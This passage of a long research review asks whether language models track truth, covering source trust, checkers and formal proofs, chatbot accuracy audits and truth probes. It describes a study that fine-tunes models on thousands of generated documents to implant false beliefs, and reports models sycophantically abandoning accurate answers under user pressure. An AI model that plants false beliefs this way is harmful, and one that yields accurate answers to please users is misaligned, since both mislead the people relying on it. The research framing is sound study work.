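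They also trained small models on arithmetic by invented writers. When some writers were accurate about nearly every operation, the models predicted that a new accurate writer would also be right about an operation absent from that writer's examples. When each writer was right about a different set of operations, the models didn't make this prediction. A truthful persona may therefore help little with sources that are excellent on one subject and poor on another.

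Sources can also appear in the prompt, as when a search engine supplies documents to a model. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting information and found that the models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. A source that repeats itself adds no evidence, so the models seem to be influenced more by how often a claim appears than by the evidence for it.

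### Implanting false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that it is often easy to teach a language model a falsehood using dubious documents. This should be hard if models learned from training documents in proportion to how trustworthy the documents were. The researchers had a language model write 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbooks, that treated a false claim as true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

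One of the 24 claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F. The fine-tuned models used the implanted claims in practical tasks, such as writing oven software, and their answers mostly stayed the same when another model presented counterarguments. A reasoning model trained on the cake claim mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still answered 450°F. Blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were much less stable under questioning.

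Slocum and colleagues also varied how credible the documents looked. Whether the people and institutions in them were real and well known, invented, or absent made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

The researchers put a warning on every document that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The warning reduced belief in the blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that they were false, but this ability did not protect them during training.

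The only kind of warning that reliably worked was an instruction, at the start of each training conversation, to pretend that the false claim was true. When the researchers later removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. They think it had learned the claim as part of a role, which fits the idea that models keep the claims of different personas separate.

These results count against the idea that models automatically discount dubious sources, but they don't refute Evans's account. Tens of thousands of consistent documents about one false claim resemble a propaganda campaign, and a majority vote would fail there too. Earlier training also made the models somewhat resistant. Implanting worked better for false claims to which the original model already assigned a higher probability, and this probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most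 tests.

One possible reason the result differs from that of the experiment with aliases is that one source there was always right and the other always wrong, whereas the names in the documents about cakes had no such record. A more decisive experiment would train a model on real publications whose accuracy researchers had measured, have equal numbers of documents make conflicting claims, and swap which publication made which claim. If models weigh sources by their record, their answers should agree with the more accurate publication.

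### What gets lost

Even when a correction survives, the model may not retain a record of where it came from. Training creates no general link between a claim and the documents behind it, whereas laboratory records link a figure to the assay that produced it. In the experiment with aliases, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to identify which source had defined an alias. The classifier failed in their standard setup but succeeded when they put the alias before the source label. So a model can treat two sources differently without keeping an easily readable record of which one it learned from. If a paper later turns out to be fraudulent, there is no simple way to remove everything a model learned from it.

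Reynolds predicts that models will keep the general patterns of a subject better than exact quotations, identifiers and lists of authors. This is plausible because a hundred articles can describe the same discovery in different words, and each helps a model learn it, but a catalogue number must be exactly right and may appear in the training text only once. A model could then describe a discovery correctly but invent the reference that a reader needs to check it. Reynolds did not measure this effect, but if the prediction is right, giving a model access to the records should reduce these errors in particular.

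A language model also stops inheriting the results of human fact finding when its training ends, as the example of the finance minister showed. To reflect errors that people discover later, a bare model would need live correction, a working way for newly discovered errors to change the system's current output.

### Testimony without a responsible speaker

Most people know Fermat's Last Theorem through testimony, the philosophical term for learning something because someone else says it. It is less clear whether a model's answer is testimony. Reynolds argues that models inherit the products of testimony without the standing of someone who testifies. A person who testifies ordinarily asserts something and takes responsibility for it, and a model does not take responsibility for anything.

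A teacher who has never melted any lead may repeat from a textbook that it melts at about 327°C. The teacher and a language model that gives the same figure are both passing on a measurement that other people made and checked. But the teacher can say which book the figure came from, and can correct it in the next lesson if the publisher announces a misprint. Students can also complain to the teacher, who has a reputation to lose.

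How much this matters depends on why testimony justifies belief. If Goldman is right that justification comes from reliable processes, a student can be justified in believing a sufficiently reliable model, just as in believing the teacher. On another view, testimony gives a hearer a special reason to believe because the speaker vouches for what they say. A model can't vouch for its answer, so its reader has to rely on evidence about how often such answers are right, as with a thermometer.

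If a company accepted responsibility for its model's answers, users would have someone to hold to account, but the model still couldn't trace its figure for the melting point of lead to a book. This changes when a person adopts an answer as their own. For example, a journalist who checks a model's figure against the records and publishes it is vouching for it, and readers can ask the journalist for the source.

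## The view that fact finding belongs to a model working with tools and checkers

A journalist who checks a model's figure against the records can keep a false figure out of the newspaper without changing the model. On a third view, researchers should therefore assess the model together with whatever checks its answers. Reynolds calls this combination an arrangement. It consists of a language model and any prompts, records, tools, sensors, checkers and human reviewers that can affect the answer to a particular question.

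The same combination of model, tools and checkers can be good for one question and useless for another. A chatbot with a search engine may reliably find a laboratory's address, but it can't find out how much lead is in a sample that nobody has measured.

Reynolds uses cause and effect to decide what belongs to an arrangement. Thousands of laboratories could measure the lead, but a laboratory is part of the arrangement only if its results can affect the answer. Otherwise every chatbot would get credit for all of human science. A reader who notices a mistake is part of the arrangement only while there is still time to correct the answer or stop someone from relying on it.

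### Five conditions for live correction

Reynolds gives computer programming as an example of live correction. A model writes a function, runs it, reads the error message or failed test, and revises the code.

Suppose the function should decide whether a year is a leap year, and the model's first version returns True for every year divisible by 4. A test runs the function on 1900, which was not a leap year, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The test prints "is_leap(1900): expected False, got True", and the model adds the missing rule. This works only if the arrangement meets five conditions.

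To find facts, a model working with tools and checkers needs target access, meaning that the relevant facts reach it. Here the computer runs the function and returns its result for 1900, which a model that only reread its own code would have to guess.

Detecting an error requires a standard that exposes it. The test includes the correct answer for 1900, which the faulty function gets wrong. The function would pass a test that checked only 2023 and 2024, because it gets both years right.

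The check must also be independent, so that it doesn't repeat the model's error. If the model wrote the test from the same mistaken rule, the expected answer for 1900 would be True and the faulty function would pass. Taking the expected answers from a published calendar would avoid this. Reynolds measures independence by how often the checker repeats the model's error when the model is wrong. If a model wrote 100 faulty functions, and its own tests passed 70 of them while tests based on the calendar passed 5, the calendar would be a much more independent check. A second model isn't necessarily an independent checker, since both models may make the same mistakes.

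Attribution means that the signal is specific enough to guide a repair. The model would learn very little from "1 test failed", but a message that names 1900 suggests that the problem is with century years.

The last condition is uptake, the ability to turn the discovery into an improvement in time. The model has to receive the message and be able to change the function before anyone uses it. The change also has to fix the general rule, since a line that returns False for 1900 alone would pass the test but leave 1800 and 2100 wrong.

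All five conditions have to hold along one connected path from the fact to the answer. Beyond that minimum, Reynolds treats them as matters of degree and gives no formula for combining them into a score. The conditions describe what an arrangement can do, which may differ from what it often does. An arrangement that makes few mistakes will have few to correct, and constant revision may be spoiling correct answers. An evaluator therefore has to count both the errors the arrangement repairs and the correct answers it makes worse.

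Corrections can be short-lived. If a user points out in a chat that 1900 was not a leap year, the model can use the correction for the rest of the conversation. But its parameters don't change, so the next user may get the same mistake. Some products save notes and load them into later sessions, which makes the correction last longer.

### What tools and feedback add

Reynolds expects each addition to a model to help only with tasks that need what it supplies. For the lead sample, the differences would look like this:

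| Addition | What it supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Records, such as a laboratory's report | A measurement that nobody has made |
| Code execution | Exact calculations and test results | Facts that the code and tests don't cover |
| Image input | The appearance of the sample | A calibrated reading of its lead content |
| Repeated sampling | Agreement among the model's own answers | Evidence from outside the model |
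| Human ratings | Information about what people approve of | The amount of lead, unless the raters checked it |

A search can run and still not return the right record. An out-of-date index may return last year's report, and a program that cuts documents into pieces may return only half of the relevant passage. A program that matches wording may find a passage that resembles an answer without containing one.

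The choice of sources matters too. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* audited six commercial chatbots using news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. But nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia came first. A search that favors English-language sites may miss an accurate local figure that has appeared only in a Hindi newspaper.

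An image can show what happened without showing where or when. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that xAI's chatbot Grok had misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. Establishing where a video comes from may also require the original upload or a witness.

In repeated sampling, a program asks the model the same question many times and keeps the most common answer. If 14 of 20 answers give the amount of lead as 3.2 mg, the program returns 3.2 mg, whatever the true amount is. Repetition can remove occasional slips in reasoning, much as a low temperature removed scattered mistakes in chess, but it can't supply a fact that the model lacks.

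Training on human ratings makes a model's output depend on what the raters approve of. If they look up each claim before rating it, their approval is evidence that the claim is true. If they mostly prefer confident or agreeable answers, the training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user even when that makes the answer less accurate.

Live feedback from users can also make answers worse. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models gave up accurate answers about the climate after users challenged them. The users' objections changed the answers for the worse, so they didn't meet Reynolds's condition of uptake. This fits what Reynolds expects from training on approval, but it doesn't show that such training was the cause.

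### Why training against a checker isn't enough

All five conditions can hold during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A wrong answer reaches the checker, the checker detects the error, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters. How well this works depends on the checker, because tests can be incomplete and a score may not show which step was wrong.

A model trained with a checker keeps what it learned but no longer has the checker. Suppose a model has learned to convert currencies in this way, and its training text gives an exchange rate of 1.08 dollars to the euro. It correctly multiplies 250 by 1.08 and answers that 250 euros are worth 270 dollars. If the rate has since risen to 1.20, the right answer is 300 dollars. The training improved the model's multiplication but gave it no way to get the current rate.

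Reynolds classifies the lasting benefit as inherited correction. It may be more valuable than the effect of human ratings, because the checker compared the model's answers with an independent standard rather than just people's approval. The deployed model gets live correction as well only if someone connects it to a current source or a working check.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics is a special case because a proof can be checked without observing the world. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules. It rejects an invalid step even if the surrounding text is convincing.

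The clearest success for a model working with a checker came in October 2026. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic and a partner called Theorem used the model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

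The project started from fuzz tests, programs that try to crash a library by feeding it large numbers of inputs. A fuzz test can find a crash but can't rule one out, since there are about 10¹⁵⁴ possible 64-byte inputs. According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, which state exactly what a proof has to show. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof for a checker called Rocq. It also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them, including one in the library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

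Claude found the proofs, but Rocq checked that the theorems follow from their definitions. Rocq would have rejected an invalid proof, however plausible. A user relying on a theorem therefore has to trust the checker, the definitions and the axioms, but not Claude's reasoning.

Errors can still get in through the definitions. In *The proof is in the spec*, a post for the verification company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that a checker can't establish whether the formal model matches the actual program or whether the specification expresses what people want from the program.

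In an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench, a language model had to translate a deliberately false step, "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51", into formal language. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's translation made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Since anything follows from an impossible assumption, the false conclusion became provable. A checker would be right to accept the proof, but a reader would learn nothing from it about the original step.

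In another of their examples, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a widely used database, carries out a procedure called Raft. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

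Anthropic's project reduced this risk by proving properties of the compiled code, so Claude didn't have to write its own summary of each program. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 starting points for tests and inputs under 64 MB, and they apply to a mathematical model of the Linux operating system on a type of processor called RISC-V. Rocq can't establish that a particular chip behaves like the model, so somebody has to test the chip.

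A short specification is easier to check than a long one. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, but the statement of the theorem fits on one line, so a mathematician can easily check that it is right. When Evans asked GPT-3.5 Turbo about the same theorem, the model could only repeat what mathematicians had established, whereas Claude and the proof checker produced a proof that anyone can check again.

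### How chatbots do on current facts

A chatbot needs a current record, and has to use it, to answer questions such as who the finance minister is or how much a benefit pays this month. A proof checker can't establish these facts.

Full Fact tested this by asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff assessed the repeated answers to 22 questions for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also presented a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

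Full Fact also checked for consistency, meaning that a model gives materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. It found clear failures in a handful of cases, including one where a model stopped giving a coherent answer. A model that answers correctly one day and wrongly the next, while the fact stays the same, fails Nozick's fourth condition, which requires a method to keep giving the right answer when small details change. Consistency alone isn't evidence of truth-tracking, though, because a model that never learned of a new policy could give the same outdated answer for ten weeks.

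A published correction may not reach a chatbot's answer. In a trial reported in August 2026, Full Fact found that chatbots made mistakes about claims both before and after it had published fact checks on them. In the later cases, either the chatbot didn't find the fact check or its answer didn't reflect it.

Journalists found similar problems a year earlier. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports significant problems of some kind, including poor sourcing, in 30% of Perplexity's answers, 36% of ChatGPT's, 37% of Copilot's and 76% of Gemini's. The chatbots had trouble keeping up with changes of leader in Europe and the election of a new pope.

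How much search helps depends on what it finds. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that neither web search nor extra reasoning was enough for models to judge claims well. The researchers then built a database of summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, and gave the models the most relevant ones with each claim. The best setup reached a macro F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the different verdicts, so a model can't score well by getting only the most common verdict right.

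PolitiFact's staff had already investigated and reached conclusions, so the models were mostly using other people's fact finding. Still, the gain shows that the models could use a good record when they had one. The weak results with web search suggest that finding the right record was harder than using it. A model also has to run a search when it needs one, which could depend on whether it can detect its own uncertainty.

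### More convincing or more knowing

Quattrociocchi and colleagues call a model with search, tools and external memory "more convincing rather than more knowing". They argue that its answers look increasingly reliable, but that it still lacks the mechanisms that normally make answers reliable.

The verification project is a counterexample, because Rocq is such machinery. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that a model's output can match the facts when external mechanisms constrain it. They deny that this changes what the model is, and Reynolds can agree, since a model working with tools and checkers doesn't have to be a knower to find facts. Similarly, a laboratory assay can determine how much lead is in a sample without anyone deciding whether the equipment knows anything.

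Their objection works better against some uses of search. A chatbot can run a search, display the results and give the answer it would have given anyway. Reynolds calls such additions decorative. They make the answer more convincing without changing its connection to the facts. A researcher can test whether a search is decorative by changing the record and seeing whether the answer changes. Whether the sources a chatbot cites support what it says is a separate question.

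The three authors also worry that chatbot users can easily skip judging the material for themselves. A search engine returns documents for people to judge, whereas a chatbot finds, selects and summarises the material in one step. But people don't necessarily end up with worse information. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

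### Results that would refute Reynolds

If Reynolds is right, an addition to the model should help most on tasks that need what it supplies. Reynolds proposes testing this with two sets of medical questions. The first set is about recommendations that appear in guidelines or institutional records. The second concerns a particular patient and requires a new observation or measurement.

Suppose a model gets 50% right on both sets. Reynolds's account predicts that search would raise the score to, say, 80% on the first set but only 52% on the second, and that a measuring instrument would do the reverse. If search alone raised both scores to 80%, that would count against the distinction between finding records and making measurements. The researchers would first have to confirm that no existing record answered the second set of questions, and that the search results had reached the model in time.

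The same reasoning applies to other additions. Image input should help a model more with recognising objects than with making precise measurements. Repeated sampling should help with slips in reasoning but not with questions about yesterday's council vote. If sampling improved those answers as much as search did, that would count against Reynolds's account. Repeated failures of this kind, across tests with predictions fixed in advance, would refute the whole account.

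Passing these tests would not establish it, because the same pattern has a simpler explanation: models do better when they have the relevant information. Reynolds accepts this and proposes a harder test, in which researchers would describe each arrangement in advance, then predict its results on new combinations of tools and tasks. If predictions based only on what information each arrangement receives are equally accurate, the five conditions add nothing to the predictions. Reynolds has so far tried the comparison method on simulated data, which can't show how real systems behave.

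One proposed experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by comparing two checkers that receive the same information and are equally accurate on their own, but differ in how often they repeat the model's mistakes. Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and each checker also gets 100 wrong. The first checker repeats 80 of the model's errors, so it can catch only 20. The second repeats 10 and can catch 90. If the simpler explanation is right, the two arrangements should correct themselves equally well. Reynolds expects the second to do better.

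However, the second checker's other 90 mistakes fall on questions that the model got right, so it raises 90 false alarms, compared with 20 for the first. If the model simply adopts the checker's answer after an alarm, the final answers contain 100 errors with either checker. The second checker helps only if a disagreement leads to a step that can settle it, such as checking the records or taking a new measurement.

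## Whether a model represents the difference between true and false

A checker catches a model's mistakes by comparing its answers with something outside the model. A model without a checker has nothing to compare its answers with, but its internal activity might still differ between true and false statements. Such a difference would be evidence against the claim that nothing inside a model marks the truth. Researchers look for this difference with a truth probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

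### How a truth probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and computes 4,096 numbers per token at each.

To build a probe, researchers collect statements that are clearly true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Ecuador". They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the final full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence.

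They then fit a classifier to these records. The simplest method is to average the activations for the true statements and subtract the average for the false ones. Suppose there were only two activations instead of 4,096, and they averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The difference is (2, 0), which researchers call a truth direction. To score a new statement, they multiply each of its activations by the corresponding number in the truth direction and add the results. A statement with activations (2.8, 5) scores 5.6, and one with (0.9, 4) scores 1.8. The midpoint between the two averages scores 4, so the classifier labels the first statement true and the second false.

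With thousands of activations and only a few hundred statements, a probe can almost always find some difference between the true statements and the false ones. Researchers therefore test the probe on new topics, such as Spanish translations or chemical symbols. They usually report the AUC, the chance that the probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

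A probe can also find a signal that has no effect on what the model says. To check for this, researchers add a multiple of the truth direction to the model's activations as it runs, which is called steering, and see whether its answers change.

Probes can distinguish true from false statements very well when the facts are simple. In *Social Priors* (2026), a direction fitted to statements about cities and Spanish translations reached an AUC between 0.94 and 1.00 in 15 models. Despite the high AUC, when the threshold was set to mislabel only 1% of false statements as true, the probe typically missed half of the true ones.

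### Early probes and the problem of negation

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell described an early truth probe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reports that the probe distinguished true statements from false ones better than the model's own predictions did, but that its scores also correlated with sentence length and word frequency. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then used simpler and less controversial statements. Their probes trained on one set of statements worked well on others, and steering a model made it more likely to call a false statement true.

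The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that such probes fail when statements are changed in very simple ways. They repeated Azaria and Mitchell's work and found that the probes didn't generalize to negated statements, even when the training data included some negations. A probe that detects truth should give "Paris is in France" a high score and "Paris is not in France" a low one. A probe that responds to how well "Paris" and "France" go together would give both a high score.

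Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the failure depends on the layer. They trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using only statements without "not". From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, so they labelled true negations false and false ones true. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds.

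One explanation is that early layers represent whether the city and country match, and later layers process the "not". A probe on an early layer would then classify "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false, because Paris and Australia don't match. Errors on negated statements are therefore a good reason to distrust probes from early layers, but they don't show that the model lacks a truth signal. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes also carried over to statements joined by "and" or "or", though they worked better with "and".

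### How general the signal is

Probes have more trouble when the test statements involve longer lists or more operations than the training statements. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of five cities reached an AUC of 0.82 on such lists, so the activations contained some information about whether the count was right. But a probe trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on the five-city lists. Similarly, probes trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, did much worse on sums with two or three.

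A probe trained on one task can fail on another even when the model has a signal common to both. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes in Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes had an AUC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, in which the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.

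Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of statement together, including the sycophantic answers, and it worked on all of them. They conclude that a model has many truth directions, some useful for almost every kind of statement and others for only one. A probe trained on one kind picks up a mixture of these directions, which may not work on another kind.

In their experiments, steering along the specialised directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. The direction that best separates true from false across subjects may therefore contribute little to the model's true answers, which is some evidence against a single truth signal that guides the model.

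### A signal for neither true nor false

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025, accepted for EMNLP 2026), Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that most probes wrongly assume falsehood is the opposite of truth. A probe with one direction must place every statement closer to true or to false, even when the model has no information about it.

Researchers tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Common probes often confidently classified the statements about invented things as true or false, even when the researchers let them give neither verdict. The probes also carried over poorly from one subject to another.

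Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then built a probe that uses every token in a sentence and learns separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither". It was more accurate and generalized better. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, and the model had a distinct signal for statements about invented things.

They take this third signal to mean that the model lacks support for calling a statement either true or false. However, every statement in that group contains made-up names, so the probe could be responding to unfamiliar names instead. Statements that pair well-known cities with facts nobody has published would be a better test.

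They also tried steering the model. They gave it the beginning of a sentence, such as "The city of Riga is in", shifted its activations along a truth direction, and compared the effect on the probability of the right country with the effect on the probability of a random word of the same length. The extra effect on the right answer was 0.44 standard deviations for their new probe's "true" direction and 0.16 for a direction found by subtracting averages. So at least some directions that probes find affect a model's answers.

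### How context changes the signal

The surrounding text also affects truth directions. Schouten and colleagues gave models a description of a picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by a conclusion, such as "The children are wet". The models had only the description, not the picture, to judge the conclusion by. The probes' scores generally responded to the description, as they should, but they often also changed when the researchers replaced it with an unrelated sentence or random characters.

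In another test, Schouten and colleagues moved the activations for the description along the truth direction. This changed the conclusion's score, which suggests that the model uses the direction when it draws inferences from a text.

Even adding a question before a statement can change the direction a probe finds between true and false. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and trained new probes. For simple facts, the new directions in the early and middle layers were almost at right angles to those found without the question. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore work badly in a chat, where people ask questions and give instructions.

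### What Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves

A program trained to predict text can represent things other than text. Othello-GPT shows how this can happen. In the game Othello, players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over their opponent's discs. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, on lists of legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

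The model learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. Classifiers could identify from its activations which squares were empty and which player's discs were on the others. The researchers then changed the activations so that one disc appeared to belong to the other player. The model then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using this information to choose them.

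Othello is an especially favourable case. The moves determine the position, and every prediction depends on that position. All the games in the training data were legal, so the model was never trained on a false record. Ordinary text leaves out most of the facts and contains mistakes and lies, and what people write next often depends on what they believe.

*Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes an experiment by Charles Jin. He trained a model on programs that control a simulated robot, and a probe could read the robot's direction from the model's activations. The probe might have learned to work out the direction by itself, so Jin changed the meanings of the robot's instructions to check. The probe could not adapt, which suggests that the model had been keeping track of the robot.

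Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained another model on taxi journeys in New York. It produced usable routes, but the map they reconstructed from it contained nonexistent flyovers and street connections. When they added road closures and diversions, the model gave impossible routes. A rough map was good enough for predicting ordinary journeys, so training hadn't forced the model to learn an accurate one.

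Even Othello-GPT represents only the game recorded in its list of moves. If someone played c4 but the list showed d3, the model would reconstruct a game that began with d3. Truth probes have the same problem, because a bare model gets information about the world only from text.

### Truth or what most texts assert

Levinstein and Herrmann warned that probes might be detecting commonly held beliefs rather than truth. Testing a probe on simple facts usually can't rule this out. For example, almost every text that mentions the location of Paris puts it in France, so a probe that detected what most texts assert would do just as well on "Paris is in France" as one that detected truth.

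Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on facts about the world also worked on fiction, including statements like "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is true only according to a book. This makes the worry more serious, because the probes must be responding to something that facts and fiction have in common, and agreement with the relevant texts is an obvious candidate.

Researchers can try to separate truth from common assertion with questions that many people get wrong. For example, people often think that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite such mistakes. The probes reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models. In four of those models, the researchers also tested measures based on the model's output, such as the probability it gave to an answer being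 true. These reached only 0.44 to 0.64. On ordinary questions, the probes and the output-based measures did about equally well.

So the activations can separate a right answer from a popular mistake when the output probabilities can't. But the probes were trained on labelled misconceptions, so they might have learned what misconceptions sound like. On other sets of questions, the same probes' AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.66. Training a probe on undisputed facts and then testing it on misconceptions would be more informative. Even then, the probe could succeed because the model had learned the right answers from encyclopedias, many of which say that Australia's capital is Canberra. That would be inherited correction, and it wouldn't show that the model had weighed any evidence.

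Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared falsehoods that people once believed, such as the claim that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light, with falsehoods that people of the same period would have rejected. On average, a truth probe gave the once-believed falsehoods a score of −1.10, compared with −0.97 for the other falsehoods and +0.41 for true statements that people also accepted at the time. The probe therefore wasn't detecting whether people had ever believed a statement. But modern writers reject the aether, so the probe could still have been detecting what writers assert today.

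Sturgeon and colleagues also fine-tuned models to answer as historical figures such as Charles Darwin. The answers were convincingly in character, but the probe scores for falsehoods that people once believed moved only 5% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. A model's answers in character can therefore differ from what a probe detects in its activations.

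A probe might also respond to how probable an answer is in a particular conversation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing a model example questions with wrong answers and a rule that rewarded wrong answers. This made a false answer to the next question more likely than the true one.

In another test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting instruction, and the false answer, "[11]", followed it. Other tests involved a character with a false belief, or placed a true and a false answer after a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." The table gives the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

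| What the probe was trained on | False answer more likely | False answer fits a character's belief | False answer follows the instruction | Both answers after a persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 | 0.607 |
| Statements in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| Statements in a chat, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

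The first column of results shows that these probes weren't just measuring how likely an answer was. The probes without the extra questions nearly always scored the wrong sum in the correct brackets higher, so they didn't distinguish truth from following instructions. The extra questions fixed this, but they resembled the tests, which makes the perfect scores less surprising. None of these tests varied how often the training texts asserted a claim, so they can't show whether the probes track that frequency.

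**Changing the texts.** Slocum and colleagues came closer by training a model on invented documents, which changed its training text about baking cakes but not how real cakes bake. They trained truth probes on unrelated general knowledge and applied them to the implanted claims. The probes mostly labelled the implanted claim true and the real fact false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. A persuasive prompt had much the same effect without any training.

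Slocum and colleagues then trained probes specifically to find implanted falsehoods. These probes caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones. The researchers warn that even when a probe caught a falsehood, this may not show that the model disbelieved it. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of those words.

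These results are strong evidence that a truth probe can follow the texts when they depart from the facts. Similarly, *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that probes detect what a model treats as true, which can differ from what is true. The paper's probe scores helped predict whether a model would take back an answer.

But the invented documents all agreed with one another and gave supporting details, so they don't show whether the signal depends on how many texts make a claim or on how good the evidence is.

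### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out, researchers would need to train a model on texts in which the most common claim conflicts with the better evidence. They could choose 200 pairs of little-known hills and remove every mention of them from the training text. They would then add survey records that give each hill's real height, such as 612 metres for one and 587 for the other, but never compare the hills in a pair.

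They would also add many more documents that say which hill in each pair is higher, without giving heights. These documents would name the right hill for 100 randomly chosen pairs and the wrong one for the other 100. Both kinds of document would use the same range of styles, so that the model couldn't simply favour formal writing.

The researchers would train a truth probe on unrelated, undisputed facts and use it to score statements about which hill is higher. The probe would be right about the first 100 pairs and wrong about the rest if it followed common assertion, but right about nearly all 200 if it followed the evidence. The researchers would also need some pairs with survey records but no common claim, to check that the model can compare heights.

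They would then train a second model with the heights in each pair swapped and the common claims unchanged. If the probe's scores reversed, that would show the scores depend on the survey records and not on how often people repeat a claim. If steering along the same direction also changed which hill the model called higher, the model would be using that signal to answer. These two results would show that a language model can represent what the evidence in its training text supports, even when most of that text contradicts it. If the scores followed the common claims in both models, the probe would be detecting what most texts assert.

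## Whether the reasons and sources a model gives produce its answer

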